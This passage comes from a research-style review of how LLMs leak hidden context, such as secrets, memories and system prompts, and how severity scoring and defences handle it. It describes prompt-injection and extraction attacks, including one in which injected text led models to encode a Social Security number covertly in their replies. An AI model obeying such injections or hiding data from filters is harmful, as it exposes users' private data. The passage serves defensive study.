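On Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the stronger wordings gave much higher accuracy, so an instruction meant to prevent open disclosure can make this attack easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about as much under every wording. The experiment used only ten secrets. The formal policy was also longer as well as firmer, so length may have contributed. The low figures for the short line and the memory file don't rule out a leak, because a decoder trained on those replies might have found a signal that this one missed.

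The researchers also followed the effect through the training of OLMo-3-32B-Think, whose developers have released versions from successive stages. Channel entropy for two-digit secrets fell from 2.91 bits in the base model, trained only to predict text, to 1.37 bits in the final model. Training on example answers lowered it by 0.98 bits, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it by a further 0.52. Training on preferences between answers made no clear difference.

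Later training therefore increased the leak, but most of it was already present in the base model, whose 2.91 bits is 3.73 bits below the level for no leakage. Suppression may not be the cause at that stage, because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions and might copy the secret into its output instead of avoiding it. A decoder can exploit either behavior, so channel entropy cannot distinguish copying from avoidance.

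### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of these number experiments. The closest independent evidence comes from the story-writing test in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. The secret word appeared in no story, but a guesser choosing between two stories was right 64 to 79 per cent of the time for five of the seven models. For the other two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was right slightly less than half the time.

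When Ari Holtzman and Peter West told the models in their experiment to avoid anything associated with the word, the guesser's accuracy on Claude Opus 4.6's stories fell from 78 to 25 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The stories still leaked information, because anyone who knew about the instruction could reverse the guess and be right 75 per cent of the time. The instruction did make the word much harder to name without a choice of stories. Guessers named it in only 2 of 210 attempts, down from 45.

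Under the stronger instruction, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret word was, but it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read the other stories could identify that secret from the lighthouse's absence.

These guessers had no special training, so the traces must be fairly easy to spot. But the secrets were single words and the task was writing fiction. The guessers learned nothing from short jokes, or from most of the models' five-paragraph essays. Secrecy instructions also had a different effect. With no instruction, the guesser was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time on four of the models, and an ordinary request not to reveal the word lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of them. A likely reason is semantic leakage, which Beeker's *Why and how AI chatbots are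 leaking our own information* describes as irrelevant information in a prompt getting into the answer. A word such as "violin" suggests a subject for a story, so a model may steer the story towards it unless told not to, whereas a number suggests very little.

*Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, a separate paper from 2026, also describes inferring hidden material from replies to harmless queries. The attacker studies a weaker substitute model instead of the target. The paper reports success rates of up to 80 per cent with black-box access to models that process images and text, and the rate rose with the number of queries. These results support the general claim that output carries traces of hidden context, but the paper does not test suppression.

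A model's avoidance of its secret can also show in its refusals. Serpa and colleagues found that one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reacted to parts of its secret in a way that might let an attacker check guesses. If a model refuses more readily when a message contains a correct fragment, a refusal is evidence that the guess is correct.

### Ordinary prompts and stored memories

People rarely ask an assistant for lists of numbers, so Fairoze and colleagues also tested 178 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The secret was a single digit. They removed every digit from the replies before the decoders used them, in case the model had simply written the secret.

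On Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder using embeddings still identified the secret in 61 per cent of 80 test cases, against 10 per cent by chance. On GPT-5.4, reply length was the best clue, with 41 per cent accuracy. All six models in this test, including GPT-5.4 nano, showed a statistically significant leak without digits. Ordinary prompts can therefore reveal something about a secret, but this secret had only ten possible values and the decoders had trained on all of them, so the finding does not extend to a PIN or an API key.

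Stored memories are a more realistic target, because a yes-or-no fact about someone can be sensitive by itself. The researchers took one user's profile from the CIMemories benchmark and gave Claude Opus 4.6 routine writing tasks with random selections of the user's memories in its context window. A decoder then tried to tell from the model's text whether a particular memory had been included. The researchers compared the decoder with a text judge, an LLM that looked for explicit mentions of the memory.

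They scored both by advantage, the share of present memories reported as present minus the share of absent memories reported as present. The decoder's advantage was 0.319 and the judge's was 0.058. The decoder reported 64 per cent of the present memories and 32 per cent of the absent ones, while the judge reported 8 per cent and 2 per cent. When the researchers made the decoder as cautious as the judge, it found 14 per cent of the present memories, 1.7 times as many as the judge.

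In one example, the model wrote an email explaining changes in the user's productivity at work. The email mentioned four days of leave for a court case, and both methods detected the memory of this leave. Only the decoder detected another memory in the context window, about two books on adoption, which the email never discussed.

A single reply gives an attacker only limited evidence. If he thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Ana had diabetes, and a decoder with these error rates reported the memory as present, his estimate would rise to about 18 per cent. For a fact that was equally likely to be present or absent, the decoder's answer would provide about 0.07 bits of information. Further replies could provide more if they gave independent clues.

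The attacker must also choose a particular memory to look for and train a decoder to recognise it. The test covered 15 memories from one profile, so it does not show how well a decoder would work on a stranger whose other memories are unknown. The test is reasonable evidence that unmentioned memories can detectably affect routine text, but poor evidence of how often an attacker could exploit this.

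Some private facts are spread across several memories, so there is no single memory to protect or test for. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, while a directory in a third session shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme. The researchers gave six memory systems 288 invented histories of this kind, followed by ordinary tasks that did not require the combined fact. With Qwen3.5-9B writing the answers, the agent disclosed the whole connection in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system. It stated the connection openly, where a text judge could find it, so this kind of leak differs from the one in the number experiments, which the paper cites as related work.

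### A nine-digit identity number

In their last experiment, Fairoze and colleagues moved from looking for accidental traces to creating a channel deliberately. They placed a random nine-digit US Social Security number in a personal assistant's files, along with up to 256,000 tokens of other material. They used prompt injection to make the model encode the digits in a harmless-looking feature of its replies. They had refined the injected text by reinforcement learning on 500 practice numbers.

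Direct requests never produced the number. The injection recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 (74 per cent) and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro (41 per cent). The paper gives higher percentages because it reports the first digit separately and counts the other eight only where the first was correct.

This experiment shows that a model that refuses to state a number may still transmit it in another form. It does not add to the evidence for inadvertent leakage, since the model was following an attacker's instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the number in plain text in 69 of its 70 trials while working out the encoding, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. A filter that searched all the generated text for the number would therefore have caught nearly every leak from Claude and none from Gemini.

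## How serious is a disclosure?

An attack success rate or a count of bits measures how much an attacker can extract, but not how much damage the attacker can do with it. Security teams have to estimate that damage to decide which flaws to repair first and which reports to reward. Vendors broadly agree that stealing another user's confidential data is serious, but they disagree about how serious it is to extract the system prompt.

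### Is a system prompt a secret?

According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt limits each customer's transactions to $5,000 a day. A customer who reads the prompt gains almost nothing if the bank's payment software also enforces the limit. But if only the prompt enforces it, a customer may be able to get the model to ignore the limit without seeing the wording. Hiding the prompt better would not correct the bank's mistake, which was to rely on a language model to control what customers may do.

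The same reasoning applies to a leaked API key, because the developer created the risk by storing the key where the model could repeat it. OWASP also argues that attackers can work out many of an application's restrictions by using it and watching its replies, so hiding the system prompt's exact wording gives limited protection.

OWASP accepts that a leak can help an attacker. In one of its scenarios, an attacker reads a prompt that forbids external links and code execution, then uses prompt injection to get past those rules. But OWASP attributes the damage to weak controls and to secrets that don't belong in the prompt, which would be dangerous even if the prompt stayed hidden.

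OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of LLM risks in August. The security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP renamed the entry to Hidden Context Exposure and extended it to tool definitions, retrieved policy documents and other text in the context window that users do not see. The severity of a leak now runs from informational to critical. The entry fell from seventh place to eighth, but the ranking combines a vote by practitioners, which has three-quarters of the weight, with data on recorded incidents, and does not measure the damage from a single leak.

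According to *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide to the new entry by the training company SecureFlag, a leak is informational if the text contains no secrets and no rules that matter for security. It can be critical if the text contains credentials, or if the application relies on the text staying secret to control who may do what. In one example, a support chatbot sends customers with a certain tier code to a premium service, and an attacker extracts the code and uses it to pose as one of those customers.

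### The prompt as property and as a guide for attackers

Many application researchers consider the prompt itself valuable. Yang and colleagues compare it to the core logic of a conventional program, with the LLM as the engine that runs it. Someone who copies the prompt can rebuild the application on the same model or a similar one. Moving sensitive material elsewhere, as OWASP recommends, does not solve this problem, because the model has to receive the instructions in order to follow them. For example, if a developer has spent months refining a tutoring assistant's teaching method, the assistant can use that method only if it is in the context window.

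Yang and colleagues' second argument is that a leaked prompt helps an attacker plan. It can reveal the names of the tools, the parameters they accept and the conditions under which the model refuses, which the attacker would otherwise have to find by trial and error. They cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, a programming agent, in which attackers could use what they learned from its prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool for reading URLs and send out configuration files. They also cite a 2024 flaw in an email assistant, in which crafted messages could expose the system prompt and bypass limits on what the assistant did.

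These cases are consistent with OWASP's view. Windsurf's tool was poorly protected before anyone read the prompt, and the leak made the weakness easier to find. The email case involved two failures at once, so it doesn't show that the leaked prompt caused the second.

The disagreement is about prompts that contain no secrets and have no security function. By OWASP's reasoning, disclosing such a prompt is nearly harmless, but the developer may still lose something of commercial value. How much depends on the product. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, presumably because most of Grok's value is in the model. A custom GPT may consist of little more than its prompt, so a copy could compete directly with the original.

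### What the leaking applications exposed

Yang and colleagues classified what they recovered from the 1,064 applications that leaked. The numbers in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share | Applications |
|---|---:|---:|
| Functional logic, such as task rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow information, such as tool calls and parameters | 5.1% | about 54 |
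| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | about 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | about 31 |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | about 17 |
| Internal rules for defending the model | 0.8% | about 9 |

An application can appear in several rows, but even if none of the smaller categories overlapped, they would total only 15.1 per cent. At least 84.9 per cent of the applications, or about 900, therefore exposed functional logic and nothing else on the list. On OWASP's view, most of these leaks were probably minor, while on the other view each of the 1,064 developers lost control of some intellectual property. The percentages are not enough to establish which view is right, because they describe what the prompts contained, not what the developers lost.

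About 52 per cent of the developers whose applications leaked had included instructions to keep the prompt private. Some had called the prompt sensitive or confidential. Many developers therefore want their prompts to stay secret, whether or not they should depend on that secrecy.

Some of the rarest kinds of disclosure are among the most damaging. Only about one leaking application in 63 exposed an access secret, but an attacker who automates queries can test hundreds of applications and use any keys they find. The personal data included home addresses and phone numbers, which a developer cannot replace as easily as a key. Most of the leaked defence rules came from one platform and concerned the underlying model, so an attacker might be able to use them against other applications that run on that model.

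### What vendors accept and pay for

All six platforms acknowledged Yang and colleagues' reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium severity and gave bounties for reporting them, while the other four assigned no formal rating. Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. That reason concerns how to fix the problem and doesn't address how much harm a leak does.

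OpenAI now also runs a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not meet its definition of a security vulnerability. One category covers third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration, in which an attacker's text reliably takes over a victim's agent. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the company will reward reports of design or implementation problems that lead to material harm. An attack on Ana's assistant through a hotel website resembles the prompt injection category. A competitor extracting a discount rule in his own session fits it much less well, because he does not take over anyone else's agent.

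Microsoft has changed its position on system prompts. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the data was. Microsoft's current classification for AI systems excludes it:

| Result of the attack | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection steals another user's data without any user interaction | Critical |
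| Prompt injection steals another user's data after one or more clicks | Important |
| The attacker extracts another user's confidential input | Important |
| The attacker extracts another user's general or public input | Low |
| The attacker extracts the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

The severity ratings Microsoft uses depend on whose data the attacker gets, how sensitive the data is, and whether a user has to do something first. Microsoft treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is to carry out.

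For attacks that infer hidden information from a model's replies, Microsoft requires the attacker to reach sufficient confidence or accuracy, but it sets no numerical threshold. A decoder that raised an attacker's estimate of the chance that Ana has diabetes from 10 to 18 per cent would probably fall short, while one that identified every two-digit secret would be much harder to dismiss. The requirement makes sense for sorting individual reports, but it could hide a cumulative risk if an attacker can combine many weak clues.

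Google's bounty for AI products also gives priority to attacks with a victim. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $15,000 for attacks that exfiltrate sensitive data from its flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 for other products. An attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product can earn $20,000. These amounts indicate which attacks Google most wants researchers to find, but they are not estimates of victims' losses.

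### How CVSS turns judgements into a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, an assessor chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, and a formula combines them into the score. The choices form a short code called a vector, so others can check how the assessor arrived at the score.

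Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) gives the vector for EchoLeak, the attack that used an email to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software vulnerabilities, gives the vector for a flaw in Open WebUI, a web interface for chatting with models. The flaw let any logged-in user read system prompts meant only for administrators.

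| Metric | EchoLeak | Open WebUI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): from where can the attacker reach the system? | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC): does success depend on conditions outside his control? | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR): does he need an account? | None, 0.85 | Low, 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI): must someone else act first? | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
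| Scope (S): does the damage reach beyond the flawed component? | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C): how serious is the disclosure? | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Integrity (I): can the attacker alter data? | Low, 0.22 | None, 0 |
| Availability (A): can he interrupt the service? | None, 0 | None, 0 |

The first four values determine how easy the flaw is to exploit:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

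The last three determine a combined loss, B:

B = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × B. For Open WebUI, B is 0.56, so the impact is 3.60. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. The two add up to 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, giving a score of 6.5. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium.

A changed scope requires a different formula:

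Impact = 7.52(B − 0.029) − 3.25(B − 0.02)¹⁵

For EchoLeak, B = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657, which gives an impact of 4.72. The exploitability is 3.89, because the attacker needed no account. With a changed scope, the formula also multiplies the sum of these two scores by 1.08, so 1.08 × 8.60 = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. Scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

The decimals suggest more precision than the underlying judgements support. The vector records no user interaction (UI) for EchoLeak, but an employee had to ask Copilot a question that would retrieve the email. An assessor who counted that question as user interaction would set UI to 0.62, which would lower the score to 8.2.

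Ramdan (2025), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The formula can produce 7.5 in at least two ways. The assessor could judge the damage to be smaller, rating the scope as unchanged and finding no effect on integrity, or could judge the attack to be harder, rating its complexity as high and keeping Microsoft's other choices. Anyone comparing the two scores therefore needs the vectors as well.

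The CVSS metric for attack complexity is particularly hard to apply to LLMs. It has two values, low and high, and low means that the attacker can expect repeated success. An injection that works in 20 per cent of attempts doesn't clearly fit either value, but that rate may be enough for an attacker who can send it to thousands of people at almost no cost.

### High or low confidentiality impact

The Open WebUI flaw exposed system prompts to logged-in users without a prompt attack. After login, the program requested a list of available models from the server, and the response included each model's system prompt. Users could read the prompts there without querying a model, so safety training could not have prevented the leak. The developers fixed this ordinary access-control flaw in version 0.8.9.

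The score depends heavily on how the assessor rates the confidentiality impact. Rating it low instead of high reduces C from 0.56 to 0.22 and the impact subscore from 3.60 to 1.41. Adding the exploitability subscore of 2.84 gives 4.25, which rounds up to 4.3.

CVSS allows a high confidentiality rating when the attacker gets everything the component holds, or only part of it if the disclosure causes direct and serious harm. The rating is low when the loss is limited and causes no such harm. Open WebUI disclosed prompts, and OSV's entry does not mention conversations or passwords, so a high rating depends on what administrators write in their prompts. The disagreement between OWASP and the application researchers therefore affects the score only through the confidentiality metric.

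The high rating is defensible because base scores assume a reasonable worst case across all the organisations that use a product, and some developers do put credentials in prompts. The case for the low rating is that such credentials are rare, as the 1.6 per cent figure suggests, and that a misplaced key should count as a separate flaw.

CVSS also lets each organisation adjust the base score to its own circumstances:

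| Judgement about the Open WebUI flaw | Score |
|---|---:|
| Published base score, with high confidentiality impact | 6.5 |
| Base score with low confidentiality impact | 4.3 |
| High impact, adjusted for an organisation with a high need for confidentiality | 8.3 |
| Adjusted for an organisation whose prompts are already public | 0.0 |

All four scores are for the same flaw. Microsoft's exemption would give the last result in every case, because it covers system prompts that an attacker extracts by interacting with a service "or otherwise".

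### Do existing scores suit attacks on LLMs?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested four scoring systems on 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types: jailbreaks with access to the model's internals, jailbreaks without that access, prompt injection, evasion, inference about training data, model theft, and poisoning or backdoors. None of these types is specific to private context, although attackers can use prompt injection to extract it.

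Besides CVSS, the researchers used DREAD, which rates five factors including the damage and the number of users affected, and the OWASP Risk Rating, which combines likelihood with impact. They also used SSVC, which sorts flaws into categories to help an organisation decide how urgently to act. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI rated every attack on every factor. The researchers averaged the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning.

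They then measured how much each factor varied across attacks, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for numerical factors and Shannon entropy for categorical ones. A factor with the same value for all 56 attacks would have an entropy of 0 and could not help rank them.

The scores varied little between attacks. Factors that were specific to conventional software and limited to a fixed set of values, such as those in CVSS, distinguished the attacks less well than more general factors did. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that LLMs need their own, more flexible scoring systems.

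Low variation is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. Most attacks on a hosted model come through a network, so they should all get the same value for attack vector. Low variation would be a fault only if the attacks differed in seriousness and the scores didn't reflect it, and showing that requires a separate measure of harm. The study also rated techniques, while CVSS rates a flaw in a particular product. The same injection could be trivial in a chatbot with no private data and critical in an email assistant, so a rater who knows only the technique may choose a middle value.

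The reliance on LLM raters adds another doubt. Averaging three ratings reduces variation, but models trained on similar text may share tendencies when they rate an attack. To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared its results with published ratings for nine known flaws. The CVSS vectors matched exactly for seven of the nine, but the SSVC ratings matched exactly for only one. They attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, such as attackers losing interest in an old flaw. That could explain a different rating for current exploitation, but it is a less convincing explanation for a different rating of technical impact.

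Even the good CVSS result may overstate how reliable the raters were. The nine flaws have identifiers from 2014 to 2019, so the models could have seen the published ratings in their training data. Most of the 56 attacks had never been scored before, so the models had no such help with them. The study is useful evidence that a generic CVSS score gives an LLM developer little information, but it does not show how well expert assessors would use CVSS on a real application.

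In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) respond to the study by scoring whole attack paths. Their example is an assistant with access to patients' health records. To steal a record, an attacker must first control what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone's connection, and then inject a prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi assign CVSS exploitability values to each step, combine them along the path, and judge the impact by what the attacker achieves at the end. A defence changes the values at a particular step, so a developer can compare how much different defences would reduce the risk.

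This approach deals with the objection about techniques, because the same injection is assessed differently in different systems. The results still depend on the analyst's judgement. Nagaraja and Bahsi take values from similar known flaws where they can, but LLM attacks often have no close equivalent, in which case they have to state their own assumptions.

### CVSS 4.0 and AIVSS

CVSS 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, addresses some of these problems. It replaces the single scope metric with separate ratings for the damage to the flawed system and to other systems. It also divides user interaction into passive and active. Passive interaction can include normal use of a product, so it describes the employee's question in EchoLeak better than the older ratings of "none" and "required". Assessors can record whether an attacker could automate the attack, though this does not change the score.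 They still have to choose between high, low and no loss of confidentiality, so the dispute over system prompts remains.

Adoption of CVSS 4.0 is incomplete. OSV published the Open WebUI entry in July 2026 with a CVSS 3.1 vector. According to Spektion, a security company, even version 4.0 does not account for the changing behaviour of AI agents and LLMs.

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to score the severity of flaws in AI agents. Huang (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with a risk score for the agent, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing defences. The agent's score uses ten amplification factors, on the principle that an agent can make a conventional flaw more dangerous. The final score should therefore differ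 between an agent that can only read one folder and one that can also send email.

The OWASP document for version 0.8 includes a warning about ordinal scales, on which ratings have an order but may not be evenly spaced. If an assessor rates an agent's independence as 0, 0.5 or 1, the step from 0 to 0.5 may add much more risk than the step from 0.5 to 1. Adding or multiplying these ratings treats the steps as equal. A similar objection applies to CVSS, since a score of 8 does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 4.

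AIVSS also starts from a CVSS score, so any disagreement about the confidentiality impact carries over into the AIVSS score. AIVSS can account for what an agent could do after a disclosure, but someone still has to decide how serious the disclosure was.

### Why bits do not measure harm

Counting the bits disclosed would avoid these judgements, but it can rank a minor disclosure above a serious one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an employee is pregnant and questions the company's assistant to find out. His uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so the answers can reveal at most that much about the pregnancy on average. If he also extracts a 300-character description of the assistant's tone, he gets about 300 bits, at an estimated 1 bit per character. That is roughly 1,000 times as much, but the employee might face discrimination, while the company might not mind people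 knowing its assistant's tone.

Measuring the single reply more carefully does not solve the problem. If the prior chance that the employee was pregnant was 5 per cent, learning that she is gives the attacker log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of information. That is still far less than the description of the tone gives.

The gain functions that Gonze and colleagues use measure how useful a guess is to the attacker, but not how much the victim loses. Their measure is a ratio of expected gains, so multiplying every possible gain by 1,000 would not change it. It can therefore be used to compare attacks on one secret, but not to judge whether one secret matters more than another.

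Bits are still useful for judging whether an attack is feasible. A reply that reveals 10 bits of a 128-bit key leaves the attacker no realistic chance of guessing the rest, while 10 bits are enough to identify almost any three-digit code. The assessor then has to consider what someone could do with the key or the code.

### The factors assessors consider

The first consideration is often whose data was disclosed. Microsoft's rules treat another user's input very differently from the system prompt, even if both came from the same context window. Severity also depends on how sensitive the data is and how confident the attacker can be that it is genuine. A prompt made up by the model may mislead a competitor, but it discloses nothing about the real prompt.

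Harm can last longer when the leaked information can't be revoked. CVSS has no base metric for the difference between a replaceable API key and a permanent medical history. Even replacing a key quickly doesn't undo what the attacker did while it was valid, so the harm also depends on how soon someone notices the leak.

Reach is the number of people or systems that one flaw affects. DREAD includes the number of users affected, and the OWASP Risk Rating includes the number of people whose personal data a flaw could disclose. In CVSS, exposing one complete medical history gets the same confidentiality rating as exposing a million if the assessor considers both losses high. For LLM applications, reach often depends on the tool channel. A malicious tool with many users can collect data from all of them, while an attacker who needs a separate conversation with each victim's agent works more slowly.

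How much repeatability matters depends on the kind of secret. An attacker who has extracted a system prompt gains nothing by extracting it again unless the developer has changed it. But each successful attack on stored memories can expose another person, so a 5 per cent success rate may be a small problem for one user and a serious one for a service with millions.

Assessors also consider what the disclosure enables. A tool's name and parameters may be harmless by themselves, but SecureFlag's guide notes that they give an attacker specific targets for later injections. Assessors have to judge how far to count those later attacks. An API key matters because of what an attacker can do with it, so the rating has to reflect more than the disclosed text, but including every conceivable consequence could make almost any leak critical.

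The travel assistant's secrets show how these factors can point in different directions:

| Disclosure | Owner | Can the owner undo it? | What it enables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | The travel company | Partly, by changing the offer | Customers can demand 15 per cent off, and competitors can adjust their prices |
| API key | The travel company | Yes, by replacing the key, but not the bookings already made | Hotel bookings at the company's expense |
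| Record of Ana's insulin | Ana | No | Discrimination or fraud aimed at her illness |
| Dates when Ana's flat will be empty | Ana | Only by changing her plans | Burglary during those two weeks |

The API key needs the fastest response, because an attacker can spend money with it immediately. The insulin record could harm Ana for the longest time, and the dates lose most of their value to a burglar when she returns in August. CVSS 3.1 would give all three the same base score of 6.5 if a logged-in stranger could extract each in the same way and an assessor rated each confidentiality impact as high without counting any later misuse.

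## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The easiest defence to add is a line in the system prompt telling the model to keep the prompt secret, but studies disagree about how well it works.

### Telling the model to keep the secret

In 2025, Das and colleagues used SPE-LLM, their framework for testing system prompt extraction, to compare three simple defences. The first adds a secrecy instruction to the system prompt. The second, called a sandwich, puts instructions before and after the prompt. The third is a filter outside the model that searches each reply for the system prompt or a long run of its words, and sends a fixed refusal if it finds either. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, in per cent, across three kinds of attack and three sets of prompts.

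| Model | No defence | Instruction | Sandwich | Filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 45.5–99.2 | 0 | 0–1.0 | 0–0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7–80.0 | 0 | 0 | 0–2.0 |
| Llama-3 | 67.3–99.0 | 0–16.5 | 0–5.0 | 0–32.3 |
| Falcon-3 | 53.5–95.2 | 1.4–78.7 | 0–6.0 | 0.5–7.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 68.0–89.4 | 64.6–74.5 | 19.2–68.0 | 0–20.9 |

The instruction stopped every attack on the two OpenAI models but made little difference to Gemma-2. (The paper's references suggest that this was TxGemma, a version for research on medicines, so it may not represent the Gemma family.)

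The figures for the single instruction need some caution. For each model and set of prompts, the paper reports exactly the same rate for all three kinds of attack, such as 6.96 per cent for Llama-3. Separate tests would be very unlikely to match every time, so each figure may come from one test. The sandwich results vary between attacks and also show strong protection for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Yang and colleagues' results for commercial applications were very different. Of the 1,064 applications that leaked, about 52 per cent already had secrecy instructions. That percentage alone doesn't show that the instructions were useless, because it leaves out the 136 applications that did not leak. But even if all 136 had instructions, which is the assumption most favourable to this defence, about 553 of the 689 applications with instructions leaked, or 80 per cent, compared with all of those without.

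The main difference between the studies is probably the attacker. Das and colleagues used three fixed kinds of query, while Yang and colleagues tried a varied set of queries on each application and needed only one to work. An instruction that blocks most of these queries still fails if one reliably gets past it.

Attackers who adapt their queries also do much better against defences that rely on instructions. Nayan and colleagues tested the sandwich defence, which puts instructions before and after the user's message, against PLeak and LeakAgent, the two programs that write extraction queries automatically. On Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model, PLeak extracted exact copies of 95 per cent of the prompts without a defence and 90 per cent with the sandwich. The sandwich worked better on GPT-2, a 2019 model, where it reduced the rate from 73 to 28 per cent.

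An attacker can also ask for the prompt in another form. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) reports tests on 46 protected prompts and seven families of models. Requests to convert the instructions into structured file formats often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, because the models treated the requests as ordinary formatting tasks. Rewriting the secrecy instructions reduced these leaks substantially on commercial models, but less on Llama-3-8B. Differences in wording and model therefore help explain why some developers' instructions fail.

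The two studies also counted leaks differently. Yang and colleagues had people read the replies, while Das and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the whole prompt. A reply that revealed half the prompt, or added a lot of other text, might not meet that threshold, so partial leaks may have occurred in some of the cases where SPE-LLM reports zero.

A secrecy instruction is still worth including because it is easy to add and stops many simple requests. But it is poor protection for anything valuable, and making it more forceful can increase the statistical leakage that Fairoze and colleagues measured.

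The filter works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions, but it detects only text that closely resembles the original. In Nayan and colleagues' adaptive tests, a similar filter cut exact copies to between 0 and 19 per cent. The average ROUGE-L score was still 0.34 to 0.66, which means the attackers obtained much of the prompt's wording. A filter is better suited to protecting the travel company's API key, because any exact copy is a leak and a key can't be paraphrased, although an encoded copy could still get through.

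### LeakBench

A defence can prevent leaks by making the application useless, so a test has to measure both leakage and usefulness. Yang and colleagues built LeakBench to do this. It has 50 system prompts, 200 attack queries for each model, and about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt. They tested seven defences on three open models from 2023 and 2024, and later added a plain secrecy instruction and their own defence, AREA.

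An LLM judge scored leakage (1 is best) and the quality of replies to ordinary questions (10 is best), both on a scale from 1 to 10. Each cell gives the leakage score first, then the quality score.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Secrecy instruction alone | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| Random Insertion | 5.37 / 7.24 | 6.02 / 7.13 | 5.40 / 6.00 |
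| Repeated Prefix | 5.66 / 7.40 | 5.63 / 7.42 | 5.67 / 6.26 |
| Fake Prompt | 5.51 / 7.11 | 6.20 / 7.21 | 5.25 / 6.30 |
| Only Local Lookup | 6.08 / 7.63 | 7.09 / 7.59 | 6.39 / 7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | not tested |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

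The first five defences change only the text of the system prompt. They keep reply quality high but allow a lot of leakage. SysVec nearly eliminates leakage on the two Llama models but makes replies much worse. On Llama-3.1, its quality score is 4.36, compared with 7.64 for a plain instruction. PromptKeeper also lowers quality, yet on Llama-3.1 it leaks more than Repeated Prefix does.

The benchmark comes from the designers of one of the defences it compares, and an LLM judge assigns its quality scores. SysVec and the text-based defences differ enough that a somewhat different judge would probably not reverse their order, but a gap of a few tenths of a point is much less certain.

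### How PromptKeeper tests a reply

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, treat detection as a statistical test. They ask whether a reply looks more like one written with the system prompt or one written without it. The answer comes from the average log-probability of the reply's tokens:

M(r) = (1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | system prompt, query, earlier tokens)

A reply that copies the system prompt should be very predictable to a model that has the prompt in its context window, so the reply's M will tend to be high. The model already calculates the probabilities needed for M as it writes the reply, so the test doesn't require running the model again.

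Before launch, the provider collects replies generated with the system prompt and without it, and records how often each value of M occurs in the two groups. For a new reply, it calculates the ratio

Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M)

where g_with and g_without are the densities of that value in the two groups. A high ratio suggests a leak. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold so that only 5 per cent of replies in the first group would pass as harmless.

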